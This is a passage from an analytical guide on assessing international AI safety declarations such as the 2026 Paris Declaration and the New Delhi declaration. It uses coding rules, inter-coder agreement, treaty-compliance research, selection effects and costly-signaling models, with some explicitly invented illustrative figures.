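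5. Have a second person code the same promises without seeing the first person's answers, and calculate how well the two agree.

### Coding the Paris Declaration

The choice of version can matter even for a text as short as the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas where results are urgent, and the copies from the Élysée and Government.nl also list verification. This difference does not affect the coding, because the sentence describes a consensus and contains no commitment. A missing word in an operative clause could affect it. The answers below are based on the Government.nl version.

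The third step removes its opening paragraphs, about shared interests and ambitions, and five later clauses that only recognize or acknowledge something. In one of these clauses, the signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening incident reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A government could never change its incident reporting and still not break a promise. In another, policy makers recognize the need for legal frameworks that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, but they do not commit to passing any law.

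Eleven promises remain. All eleven answers on deadlines, reviews and consequences are "no", so the table leaves those questions out.

| Promise | One responsible group? | Measurable result? | Way out? | Third party can judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Reinforce technical cooperation | No | No | No | No |
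| 3. Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardized format | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Create a public shared repository | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Yes | No | No |
| 7. Support evaluation by independent evaluators | Developers | Yes | Yes | No |
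| 8. Implement mechanisms for shutting models down | Developers | Yes | No | No |
| 9. Work on a clear internal governance structure | Developers | No | No | No |
| 10. Share information and set up reporting and early warning | No | No | No | No |
| 11. Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | Yes | No | No |

Only three promises (6, 8 and 11) name both a responsible group and a measurable result without leaving a way out. Two of these fall on developers. The whistleblower promise is the only one of the eleven that falls on governments alone, even though heads of government signed the text.

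That promise is also among the easiest to check. An assessor can look for a secure channel through which an AI company's employee can report a systemic risk, since the channel would be useless if nobody outside government could find it. The clause also says people should be able to use it without fear of legal or professional retaliation, so the assessor can look for a law that protects them. People could still disagree about which concerns are "on reasonable grounds" and whether an existing hotline for financial fraud would be enough.

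Outsiders can easily find a published report, but the promise to publish evaluation findings covers only "non-sensitive" ones, and the text does not define sensitivity or specify who decides. A developer could withhold every result about cyberattacks on security grounds, perhaps with good reason, and outsiders could not tell whether it had withheld too much. The declaration also doesn't specify the standardized format or make anyone responsible for designing it, so a signatory could say that it was waiting for one.

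Developers promise to implement "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This is more specific than most of the text, because a promise about public products could easily leave out internal use. However, it requires developers to be able to stop a model without saying when they must, and the declaration sets no level of danger that would trigger a shutdown. Stanciuc likewise reported that it has no shared risk limits. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, went further than the wording by summarizing the promise as companies shutting down their systems when things go awry. The phrase "within their control" also excludes copies of a downloadable model that other people run on their own computers.

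In the clause on independent evaluation, developers promise their support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The result counts as measurable because an assessor can check whether an outside evaluation took place. If one did, the assessor can confirm that the developer kept its promise. But a developer that refuses one can say that the evaluation was not appropriate, or that it had no such arrangement before, so an assessor would struggle to show that the developer broke its promise.

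Promise 5, on safety standards, is harder to classify because the declaration alone doesn't show how much it will require. It requires "strict compliance" under the oversight of national authorities, so for companies, it is the only promise whose performance a third party can judge. Governments would be overseen by their own authorities. Where those authorities have neither set nor recognized standards for frontier models, there is nothing to comply with. If a regulator adopts detailed standards, this could become the most demanding clause in the text, much as courts gave content to antitrust law.

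### What the text leaves out

None of the promises has a deadline, so observers can establish that one has been kept but hardly ever that it has been broken. If a government had promised a whistleblower channel by June 2027, anyone could check in July whether it had kept the promise. Without a date, a government that has no channel after three years can say it is still working on one. An assessor can choose a date, such as one year after signature, and report what exists by then, but should make clear that the signatories never agreed to that date.

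The declaration also does not name a body to collect progress reports, set a meeting at which signatories must account for themselves, or specify what happens to a signatory that does nothing. Nichols noted that it was not yet clear how the commitments would be enforced.

Missing clauses are common even in treaties. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, found that about half of a random sample of agreements registered with the UN had no provisions for resolving disputes. Among environmental agreements, more than two-thirds had none. Koremenos (2011) gives three possible reasons why a treaty might lack a clause. The problem may not require one, another feature such as very precise wording may serve the same purpose, or states may deliberately omit a useful one.

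The second reason explains little in the Paris text, which is seldom worded precisely enough to make a review body unnecessary. The first might apply to the shared repository, since anyone could see whether it existed. It does not apply to the shutdown mechanisms, which outsiders can inspect only if the developer lets them. The lack of any reviewer is a weakness for that promise, whatever the negotiators' reasons for omitting one.

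### Checking the answers with a second coder

Several answers in the table are debatable. On the question about measurable results, a second coder might disagree with two of them, answering "yes" for the common framework because a framework is a document that somebody could publish, and "no" for independent evaluation because "support" could mean almost anything.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
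|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| First coder: no | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The coders agree on 9 of 11 promises, or 82%. That figure flatters them, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

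κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Each coder answered "yes" for 6 promises out of 11. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "yes" with probability 6/11 × 6/11 and both would say "no" with probability 5/11 × 5/11. These add up to 61/121, so *p*ₑ is 0.504. Kappa is therefore (0.818 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The coders achieved a little under two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance.

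With only eleven promises, kappa is unstable. If the second coder had also counted the governance structure as a measurable result, kappa would have fallen to 0.44. Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. If the first coder found a third party in one promise and the second found none, they would agree on 10 of 11 promises, but kappa would be zero because chance alone would produce that much agreement. On deadlines, where both would answer "no" eleven times, kappa cannot be calculated because the formula divides zero by zero. An assessor should report the raw agreement next to kappa and list the disputed clauses.

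The coders can then discuss their disagreements and rewrite the rules that caused them. For instance, they might decide that a "framework" counts as measurable only if the text specifies what it must contain. They should report the kappa from before this discussion, since the two sets of answers are no longer independent afterwards. High agreement shows only that the coders applied the rules in the same way, and the rules themselves could still be bad.

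### The New Delhi declaration under the same rules

The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration, issued in New Delhi in February, contains far fewer promises. The copy on an Indian embassy's website lists 87 countries and two international organizations as signatories, one country more than in Nolan's report. The signatories "recognize" something six times and "take note of" initiatives another six, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of security tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons, and a network of scientific institutions. The word "voluntary" appears ten times and "non-binding" three times, while neither appears in the Paris text.

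Only two clauses commit the signatories to act. They will "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, while respecting national sovereignty, and they "remain committed" to advancing their shared aspirations.

| | Paris Declaration, November 2026 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses that only recognize, acknowledge, underscore or take note | 5 | 14 |
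| Promises | 11 | 2 |
| Promises that name one responsible group | 5 | 0 |
| Promises with a measurable result | 6 | 0 |
| Promises with a deadline | 0 | 0 |
| Promises that leave a way out | 3 | 1 |
| Promises with a third party able to judge performance | 1 | 0 |
| Promises with a scheduled review | 0 | 0 |
| Promises with a stated consequence | 0 | 0 |

The two New Delhi promises are so general that it is hard to imagine how a state could break them. A state could comply by attending another summit. By contrast, the Paris text gives an assessor six results to look for.

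Adding the rows into a single score would be a mistake, because a drafter could raise the score by dividing one duty into three, and one clause with a date and an inspector might matter more than ten without them. The table is more useful as a list of what to investigate next, starting with disclosure, shutdown and whistleblowing in the Paris text.

### Why strict wording does not prove constraint

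A text can pass all eight questions and still have no effect. Abbott and colleagues illustrate this with another speed limit. Suppose drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign reading "55" is precise but slows nobody. A sign reading "drive slowly" is vague, but if drivers take it to mean ten miles per hour below their normal speed, they will slow to 40. The precise rule has an effectiveness of 0 and the vague one 10. The eight questions cover how well a text defines *L* and who can check it, but not depth, which also depends on *B*.

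Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates three features of an agreement that people often confuse: its legal form, how much it requires, and how it handles monitoring and violations. Negotiators settle all three at once and can trade one for another. A government nervous about a legally binding duty may accept it in return for an easier target or weaker inspections. If the same promise were not legally binding, that government might agree to a harder target and closer monitoring.

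A treaty might oblige each state to ensure that its developers test frontier models "in accordance with national practice". A non-binding declaration might instead have developers promise to run five named tests before each release and publish the results within 30 days, with an outside panel reporting every year on which developers have done so. An assessor who looked only at legal form would wrongly rank the treaty higher, because the declaration is more demanding and would be much easier to check.

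A treaty can also make existing plans official. In 2002, the United States and Russia signed a legally binding treaty on reducing nuclear weapons. According to a White House fact sheet cited by Raustiala, it codified reductions the two presidents had already announced. The treaty may have made the cuts harder to reverse, but its legal form is no evidence that it caused them.

Raustiala also doubts that precision is an advantage in itself, since its value depends on who reviews performance. A broad standard may work better than a precise rule if a capable institution can fill in the details later. This matters for AI because a test written into a declaration in 2026 could be useless for the models of 2028. But a broad standard has this advantage only if such an institution exists. The Paris Declaration has broad standards and no international reviewer, so the signatories fill in the details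 themselves.

Depth also varies among the signatories of the same text. Raustiala notes that powerful states can usually shape agreements to suit themselves, which tends to leave weaker states with more of the adjustment. A clause may require large changes from a small state with no testing agency and none from the state that drafted it.

### Whether monitoring clauses keep states away

If monitoring and enforcement clauses threatened to constrain states, states might avoid treaties that contain them. Bernauer and colleagues tested this by counting how many countries had ratified each of their 211 environmental treaties by 2006. They compared treaties with and without particular features, allowing for how long each treaty had been open and the kind of problem it addressed.

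| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Distinguishable from no effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific quantitative targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring provisions | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement provisions | 6% more | No |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more | Yes |
| Assistance to all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Assistance to developing countries | 648% more | Yes |

States were more reluctant to join treaties with specific targets, but monitoring and enforcement clauses did not seem to deter them. Bernauer and colleagues consider this moderately good news because it suggests that negotiators do not always have to weaken a treaty to attract members.

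They also acknowledge another possible explanation, that the monitoring and enforcement clauses in environmental treaties may be mostly nominal. If governments know that no inspector will come, such a clause gives them no reason to avoid joining. The coding recorded only whether a clause was present, so it could not show whether this explanation is right. It would fit Poirier and Hoffman's finding that oversight provisions were not associated with better results.

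The study also covers only treaties that negotiators finished. If they softened the duties while negotiating to bring in more countries, the most demanding versions never reached the data. Bernauer and colleagues therefore think they probably underestimated how much specific obligations, and perhaps monitoring and enforcement, deter states from joining. The study measured who joined, so it does not show whether members changed their conduct afterwards.

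An assessor can still learn more from a specific target than from a monitoring clause, because states behave as though a specific target could harm their interests. An assessor can learn little from a monitoring clause until they know whether the monitor has staff, can access what it is supposed to inspect, and has ever reported a failure.

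## Who signed, and what they would have done anyway

States are more reluctant to join treaties with specific targets, so those that join are not a random sample. Some join because they already meet the target or expect to soon. An observer who credits the treaty when these states meet the target is mistaking a selection effect for an effect of the treaty. To avoid this error, an assessor has to study the signatories as well as the text, and estimate *B*, what each signatory would have done without the commitment.

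### High compliance with easy promises

By the early 1990s, many scholars of international law had concluded that states generally keep their treaties, with little need for punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought it might only show that most treaties required little.

"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compares treaties to school concerts. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed her district's orchestras, which now rehearse 75% less. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. Orchestras in both districts make few, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched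 to easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that they agreed to things they found easy to do.

An assessor has to estimate a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest making a rough estimate of what states would have done from their conduct at the time of signing, or by extending the trend of the preceding years. Several famous agreements look shallow by these measures. When the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based missile launchers in 1972, the United States was not building any, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Their 1979 agreement left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals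 came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Amendments from 1990 onward required much deeper cuts, so the protocol's first version is a better example of a shallow agreement than the protocol as a whole.

A simple model explains why shallow treaties might be common. Two states each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain even more by cheating while the other kept its word. Each therefore threatens to answer cheating by returning to high tariffs for a set number of periods. In Downs and colleagues' numerical example, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even the threat of permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend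 on the model's assumptions, including how much states value the future, but in general deeper promises need stronger deterrents. States that are unwilling to punish each other will therefore tend to sign shallow treaties and then comply with them.

The history of trade rules fits this model. The agreement that created the World Trade Organization removed more trade barriers than earlier agreements and made punishment easier. Previously, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorized sanctions only once. Retaliation now goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it.

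Some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War look like exceptions. The first START treaty cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40% without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that the cut seems deep, but they doubt the baseline it is measured against. The Soviet political system was collapsing, so earlier Soviet weapons production is a poor guide to what Soviet leaders, or the Russian government that followed, would have built without a treaty.

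### Breaches that nobody intended

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes were the best-known defenders of the more optimistic view. They argued that states seldom break treaties deliberately. Breaches usually happen because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or skill to comply, or social and economic conditions have changed beyond the government's control. They therefore recommended clarifying the rule, offering help and making everyone's conduct more visible. Sanctions are expensive, powerful states mostly impose them on weak ones, and retaliation over a minor breach can destroy cooperation that was otherwise working.

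Downs and colleagues answered with the example of the Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923 and limited the size of warships. It left some terms undefined, such as "naval base" and "fortification", so countries could honestly disagree about how it applied to Japan's Pacific islands. But it limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, and two American ones weighed close to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced. Ambiguous wording can't explain a false figure for a ship's size, and these navies could plainly have built smaller ships.

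Both explanations are plausible for AI. A small state that promised to evaluate frontier models and has not done so may be unable to hire anyone who knows how. If another government offers trained staff and the small state still does no testing, lack of capacity becomes a less convincing explanation. It is a poor explanation for a state with several frontier developers and a large technical civil service.

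### One data set, two answers

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. A member that accepts the article promises, among other things, not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. In 2000 Beth Simmons studied whether this promise changed governments' behavior, using annual data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997.

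Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 observations (26%), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76%) for non-signatories. After controlling for economic conditions and other measurable influences, Simmons still found that signatories were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. She argued that a government accepts Article VIII to reassure markets, and that breaking the promise afterwards would damage its reputation.

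Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalyzed the same data to find out when the improvement began. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before signature. In those years, their conduct was already statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had signed. IMF staff contributed to this by usually urging countries to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII.

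The difficulty is that governments also differ in ways nobody can measure, such as how committed their leaders are to open markets. Let *T* be the effect of the treaty on restrictions, and let *e* stand for a government's unmeasured inclination to restrict. If the two groups are alike in everything that researchers can measure, then

observed gap = *T* + (average *e* of signatories − average *e* of non-signatories)

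Suppose the treaty reduces restrictions by 5 percentage points, and signatories' attitudes would have kept restrictions 20 points lower anyway. A researcher who can't measure attitudes will see a 25-point gap and may attribute all of it to the treaty.

Von Stein tried to separate the two parts with a statistical model that jointly estimates which countries sign and which restrict, and allows the unexplained portions of the two decisions to be correlated. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, meaning that countries more inclined to sign than their measured characteristics would predict were also less inclined to restrict. Once the model accounted for this, the treaty seemed to have little effect of its own.

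The early improvement may also have occurred because governments removed restrictions in anticipation of signing, in which case the treaty caused the change before they signed it. Von Stein rejected this explanation, partly because conduct was best in the year of signature and then worsened, whereas a government worried about its reputation would have more reason to behave well after signing. Countries that eventually signed also restricted less than those that never did, even long before signature. Both facts favor selection, but neither rules out some anticipation.

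Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments inclined to comply and make them comply more than they otherwise would, so proof of screening does not rule out constraint. They also objected to von Stein's model, which depends on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed, and argued that selection explained little of the difference between the two estimates. When they instead compared signatories with non-signatories that had similar measured characteristics, they found an effect close to Simmons's original one.

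Both sides of the exchange accept that simply comparing signatories with everyone else is misleading. They did not settle how much Article VIII constrained governments, because the answer depends on assumptions about attitudes that nobody observed. Thirty years of data on more than a hundred countries left that much room for disagreement, so an assessor should be skeptical of any precise estimate of how much an AI pledge constrains the few dozen states that signed it last year.

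### Signing without meaning to comply

The IMF discouraged countries from accepting Article VIII until they were ready. Most treaties have no such gatekeeper, so governments with bad records can join. Selection may then make a commitment look worse than it is.

The Convention Against Torture is the standard example. Hathaway, in *The Cost of Commitment* (2003), pointed out that Afghanistan and Colombia, where the state regularly tortured people, ratified it in 1987, while Belgium and Iceland waited until the second half of the 1990s. She argues that a government considers both how hard it would be to comply and how likely it is that anyone will make it comply. Suppose a democracy would need 10 units of police reform, and its courts are 80% likely to insist on it. The democracy can expect to carry out 0.8 × 10, or 8, units of reform. A dictatorship might need 40 units but face only a 5% chance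 that anyone could force it to reform, so it can expect to carry out 2, which gives it less reason to hesitate over ratifying even though it is further from compliance.

Hathaway (2007), in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, predicted that a poor record would deter democracies, but not autocracies, from joining human rights treaties. Her data include enough democracies with poor records to test this, with 1,051 yearly reports of torture in countries that scored at least 6 out of 10 for democracy. Her earlier, simpler comparisons fit her account better than rival accounts, though she called them far from conclusive.

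A dictator who loses little by signing a treaty still needs a reason to sign it. In 2008 the political scientist James Vreeland found that dictatorships with several political parties were more likely than other dictatorships both to practice torture and to join the UN Convention against Torture. Where some opposition is legal, more people risk challenging the government, and the government tortures some of them. Opposition parties also press for concessions, and the government gives up little by joining a treaty.

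James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff proposed in 2011 that dictators who torture sign the Convention to show their opponents that they intend to stay in power. The signal is credible because the Convention makes a dictator who keeps torturing more likely to be prosecuted if he loses power. Hollyer and Rosendorff found that dictators who signed stayed in office longer and faced less opposition, as this theory predicts. On their account, the treaty affects domestic politics, but not in the way its drafters promised.

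The more familiar explanation is that governments sign to win favor abroad. Nielsen and Simmons (2014), in *Rewards for Ratification*, reasoned that governments would regularly ratify for rewards only if they regularly received them, since they would otherwise learn not to expect them. They found almost no rewards in their data, which counts against this motive, though they could not observe what leaders privately hoped for. They also doubted that donors would give aid in return for a signature when they could investigate conduct directly. When the US Congress restricted aid to severe human rights abusers in 1975, it ordered detailed reports on each country's practices and did not rely on lists of ratifiers.

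A head of government who signs an AI declaration gets a photograph with other leaders and coverage on the evening news. These rewards are small, but they may still outweigh the expected drawbacks of signing. In Hathaway's terms, a signature is most informative when it comes from a government that would have to change its behavior to comply and faces courts, legislators or rivals who could force it to.

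### Four estimates of one invented pledge

Selection can bias an estimate in either direction, so the choice of method matters. Suppose 20 countries pledge that at least 70% of the large AI models their developers release will first undergo an outside safety test. Another 20 countries that also have AI developers do not sign. The pledge takes effect at the end of Year 2.

| Average share of releases with an outside test | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
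|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 50% | 60% | 74% |
| Non-signers | 30% | 34% | 38% |

In Year 3, 16 of the 20 signers meet the target, compared with 4 of the 20 non-signers. A press release could accurately report 80% compliance even if 11 of those 16 signers already met the target in Year 2, before the pledge.

Here more testing is better, so the pledge's effect is *A* − *B*, where *A* is actual conduct, 74, and *B* is what conduct would have been without the pledge. Each method below estimates *B* differently.

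| Comparison | What it assumes signers would have done | *B* | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers with non-signers in Year 3 | The same as non-signers | 38 | 36 |
| Signers in Year 3 with signers in Year 2 | No change | 60 | 14 |
| Difference-in-differences | The same gain as non-signers | 64 | 10 |
| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for the earlier trend | Their own earlier gain again | 70 | 4 |

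Difference-in-differences subtracts the non-signers' change from the signers' change, which here gives (74 − 60) − (38 − 34) = 10. It allows the two groups to start at different levels and removes the effect of anything that affected both equally, such as an alarming accident in Year 3. But it assumes that without the pledge, both groups would have improved by the same amount.

The Year 1 figures give a reason to doubt that assumption. Between Year 1 and Year 2, before the pledge took effect, signers gained 10 points and non-signers only 4. If signers had gained another 10 points, they would have reached 70% without the pledge. Non-signers gained 4 points in both periods, so there is no sign of a general acceleration to adjust for, and the estimated effect of the pledge falls to 4 points.

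Now suppose the signers spent Year 2 negotiating the pledge and told their developers to start testing in preparation. Their early gains would then be part of the pledge's effect. Measured from Year 1, the effect would be (74 − 50) − (38 − 30), or 16 points. The same six numbers can therefore give an estimate of 4 or 16 points, depending on when the pledge began to influence behavior. Interpretations of the Article VIII data differed on the same question.

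Non-signers may also react. If 3 of the 4 points they gained in Year 3 came from developers who copied the signers' tests, an unaffected comparison group would have gained only 1 point, and the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate would rise from 10 to 13. Copying is likely in AI because developers compete for the same customers and hire one another's staff.

### Following one decision through the documents

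No AI pledge has forty comparable signatory countries with frontier developers. When only two or three governments matter, averaging across them is of little use. An assessor can learn more by reconstructing how one of them reached a particular decision, a method political scientists call process tracing.

Suppose a ministry hires 40 model testers eight months after its prime minister signed a declaration. The assessor looks for the earliest document that proposes the posts. If a budget request from before the negotiations already asked for 40, the declaration probably did not create them, though it may have protected them from later cuts. If the request was for 10, and officials raised it to 40 after the summit despite the finance ministry's objections, the case for an effect is much stronger. The assessor would still need to rule out other causes, such as a cyberattack in the same month.

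A memo that cites the declaration is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials cite whatever helps them get money. Records of an argument are better evidence, especially if they show that someone who opposed the posts gave way because of the public promise. The order of events can also mislead. If negotiators wrote their government's existing plans into the declaration, the government will appear to be following the declaration when it carries out those plans.

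Publication dates can only sometimes show whether a pledge led a company to adopt a policy. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frontier safety policies in 2023, so the company pledge at the Seoul summit in May 2024 can't have caused those first versions. Google DeepMind published its policy four days before companies announced the pledge. It might have done so anyway, or it might have hurried to have something ready for the summit. Only internal emails or the recollections of people involved could show which.

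### Counting flags and weighing them

Because American and Chinese companies train nearly all frontier models, a long list of signatories can cover very little of that activity. One way to show this is to give each country a weight *w* for its share of frontier development and add up the weights of those that signed:

*W* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *s* is 1 for a country that signed and 0 for one that did not. The weights below are invented for illustration: 75% for the United States, 20% for China and 5% for all other countries together. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how to divide the last 5%.

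| Commitment | Countries | United States | China | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | 95–100% |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | 20–25% |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 | Yes | Yes | 95–100% |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 | No | Yes | 20–25% |
| Call for Control, at launch in September 2026 | 20 | No | No | 0–5% |

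Twice as many countries signed the Paris statement as signed the Bletchley Declaration, but they had only about a quarter of the weight. Weight measures how much of the relevant activity a commitment could reach, not how much it requires. The New Delhi declaration has many signatories and a high weight, but its two promises are so general that no signatory had to change anything.

The choice of weights is open to dispute. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its parent company in California, so Britain's weight depends on which country the assessor assigns the company to. Countries without frontier developers can also have leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and the European Union can set conditions for models sold there. An assessor should try several sets of weights and report whether the ranking changes. In this table, only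 an extreme choice of weights would make the Call for Control look broader than the Bletchley Declaration.

### Who would have to give something up

Appeals of this kind often ask people other than the signatories to act. This is easy to check in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) by comparing the names with the requests in the text. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. It also asks governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could convene states when models reach certain levels of capability.

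The launch list includes Iceland, Moldova, Kenya and Latvia, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Their leaders may be sincere, but most of the cost of mandatory testing would fall on companies in other countries. Britain, France, India and Japan were not on the list at launch. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's signature is more interesting because the Commission enforces EU rules on AI models and could have to act on what she endorsed.

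Such a list may also matter as a step towards joint rules. Chatham House argued in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate on AI. Countries that could not influence an American developer alone might do so by setting the same conditions for access to their markets. An assessor should look for those joint rules.

The World AI Cooperation Organization has a very different membership. AsiaOne lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. China is the only founder with frontier developers, and it gains the organization's headquarters, in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes aims such as AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. These aims don't give Chinese regulators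 an obvious reason to treat those developers differently.

Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement and, two months later, the Call for Control. A country can support both, but Kazakhstan did so without any visible adjustment, which suggests that neither required it to give up much.

### What a refusal means

In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which 58 countries supported. Vice President J. D. Vance, whom the Norwegian government's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris* lists as a participant, warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government gave almost the opposite kind of reason, objecting that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

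On Hathaway's account, a government may refuse to sign because it takes promises seriously and expects to be held to them. That could explain the American refusal, but the statement required so little that disagreement with its message is a simpler explanation. Britain complained that the text did too little. Its refusal is therefore not evidence that the statement would have constrained its signatories, and the American refusal probably isn't either.

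Non-signatories can be a bad comparison group. The two countries that refused to sign had government institutes that tested frontier models, while most of the 58 signatories had none. Comparing the two groups after the summit would have made it look as if signing reduced testing, even though the difference existed before anyone signed.

A government's absence from a list is weaker evidence of opposition than a public refusal. The government may not have been asked, its officials may have needed more time, or it may have preferred a different route. Britain was missing from the launch list of the Call for Control, which Norway had helped to initiate. Less than two months later, the two countries signed a non-binding statement on working together on model testing and exploring international oversight of advanced AI, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).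 Britain may therefore have had no objection to the Call's aims.

A government can also restrain developers without promising other countries anything. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively, with few rules. Export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. If the United States later joined an agreement on controlling model releases, an assessor would have to include these earlier restrictions in *B*. Otherwise, the assessor would credit the agreement with a power that the US government was already using.

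### When companies sign for themselves

Some of the parties that matter most are companies, not governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the November 2026 text that Stanciuc calls the Paris Call and the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration. In December, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia as signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that followed a meeting between developers and King Charles III.

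Selection also affects which companies appear on these lists. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results can sign another pledge and change almost nothing, while its competitors may stay away because they do less. If the signatories then publish more safety information than other companies, that difference may predate the pledge by years. It would be better to compare signatories with similar companies that declined the same invitation. Hosts usually publish only the names of those who accepted, so an assessor should ask them for the full list of invitations.

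## What the promise costs to make and to break

Selection makes the effect of a commitment hard to measure, but if only governments that mean to comply are willing to join, an observer can learn something about a government's intentions from its decision to join. Whether only those governments join depends on what a government gives up by making the promise and what it would lose by breaking it.

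The economist Michael Spence worked out the underlying theory in 1973, using the job market. Employers can't see how able applicants are, and every applicant claims to be able. If a degree brings a higher wage and able people find it easier to get one, they may think the wage is worth the effort while less able people don't. Employers can then treat the degree as evidence of ability. Spence assumed that education did not make anyone more productive, as Quek notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), so employers in his model value a degree only for what it shows about ability.

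### What makes a signal credible

A costly signal is a statement or act that an insincere party would find too expensive to imitate. Let *V* be the value of being believed, *S* the cost of the signal to a sincere party, and *I* its cost to an insincere one. The signal separates the two if

*S* < *V* < *I*

A sincere party then gains by sending the signal, and an insincere party would lose by copying it.

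Suppose 20 governments are considering a pledge on AI testing. Eight intend to keep it and twelve don't, but outsiders can't tell which are which. Each government gains 10 units of benefit, in goodwill and access to other countries' research, if others believe its pledge.

| What signing involves | Cost if sincere | Cost if insincere | Who signs | Sincere share of signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration with nothing to check | 1 | 1 | All 20 | 40% |
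| A payment of 8 to a shared testing fund | 8 | 8 | All 20 | 40% |
| A payment of 12 to the same fund | 12 | 12 | Nobody | None sign |
| Inspections of AI developers | 4 | 15 | The 8 sincere governments | 100% |

Signing the declaration costs so little that all 20 governments do it, so an observer who thought 40% of them were sincere has no reason to change that estimate. They would all still sign if it cost 8, and at 12 even the sincere ones would refuse. Inspections distinguish the two groups because they cost insincere governments more. Every government pays 4 to host the inspectors, but an insincere one also expects to lose 11 when the inspectors discover that its developers are skipping tests.

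This assumes that inspectors always discover the skipped tests. If they discover them with probability *p*, an insincere government expects to lose 4 + 11*p*, which exceeds 10 only if *p* is above about 55%. If inspectors are less reliable than that, all 20 governments sign, and the observer learns no more from the signatures than from the declaration.

Charging sincere and insincere governments the same amount can separate them if being believed is worth more to one group than to the other. If it were worth only 5 to the insincere governments, they would refuse to pay 8. But if it were worth 50 to them, a charge of 12 would drive away the sincere governments and leave only the insincere ones.

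Competition between AI developers makes a good signal harder to find. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that companies can send cheap signals without changing much, while expensive ones may be incompatible with commercial success. A developer that delays a model for six months of extra tests may lose its customers to a less careful one.

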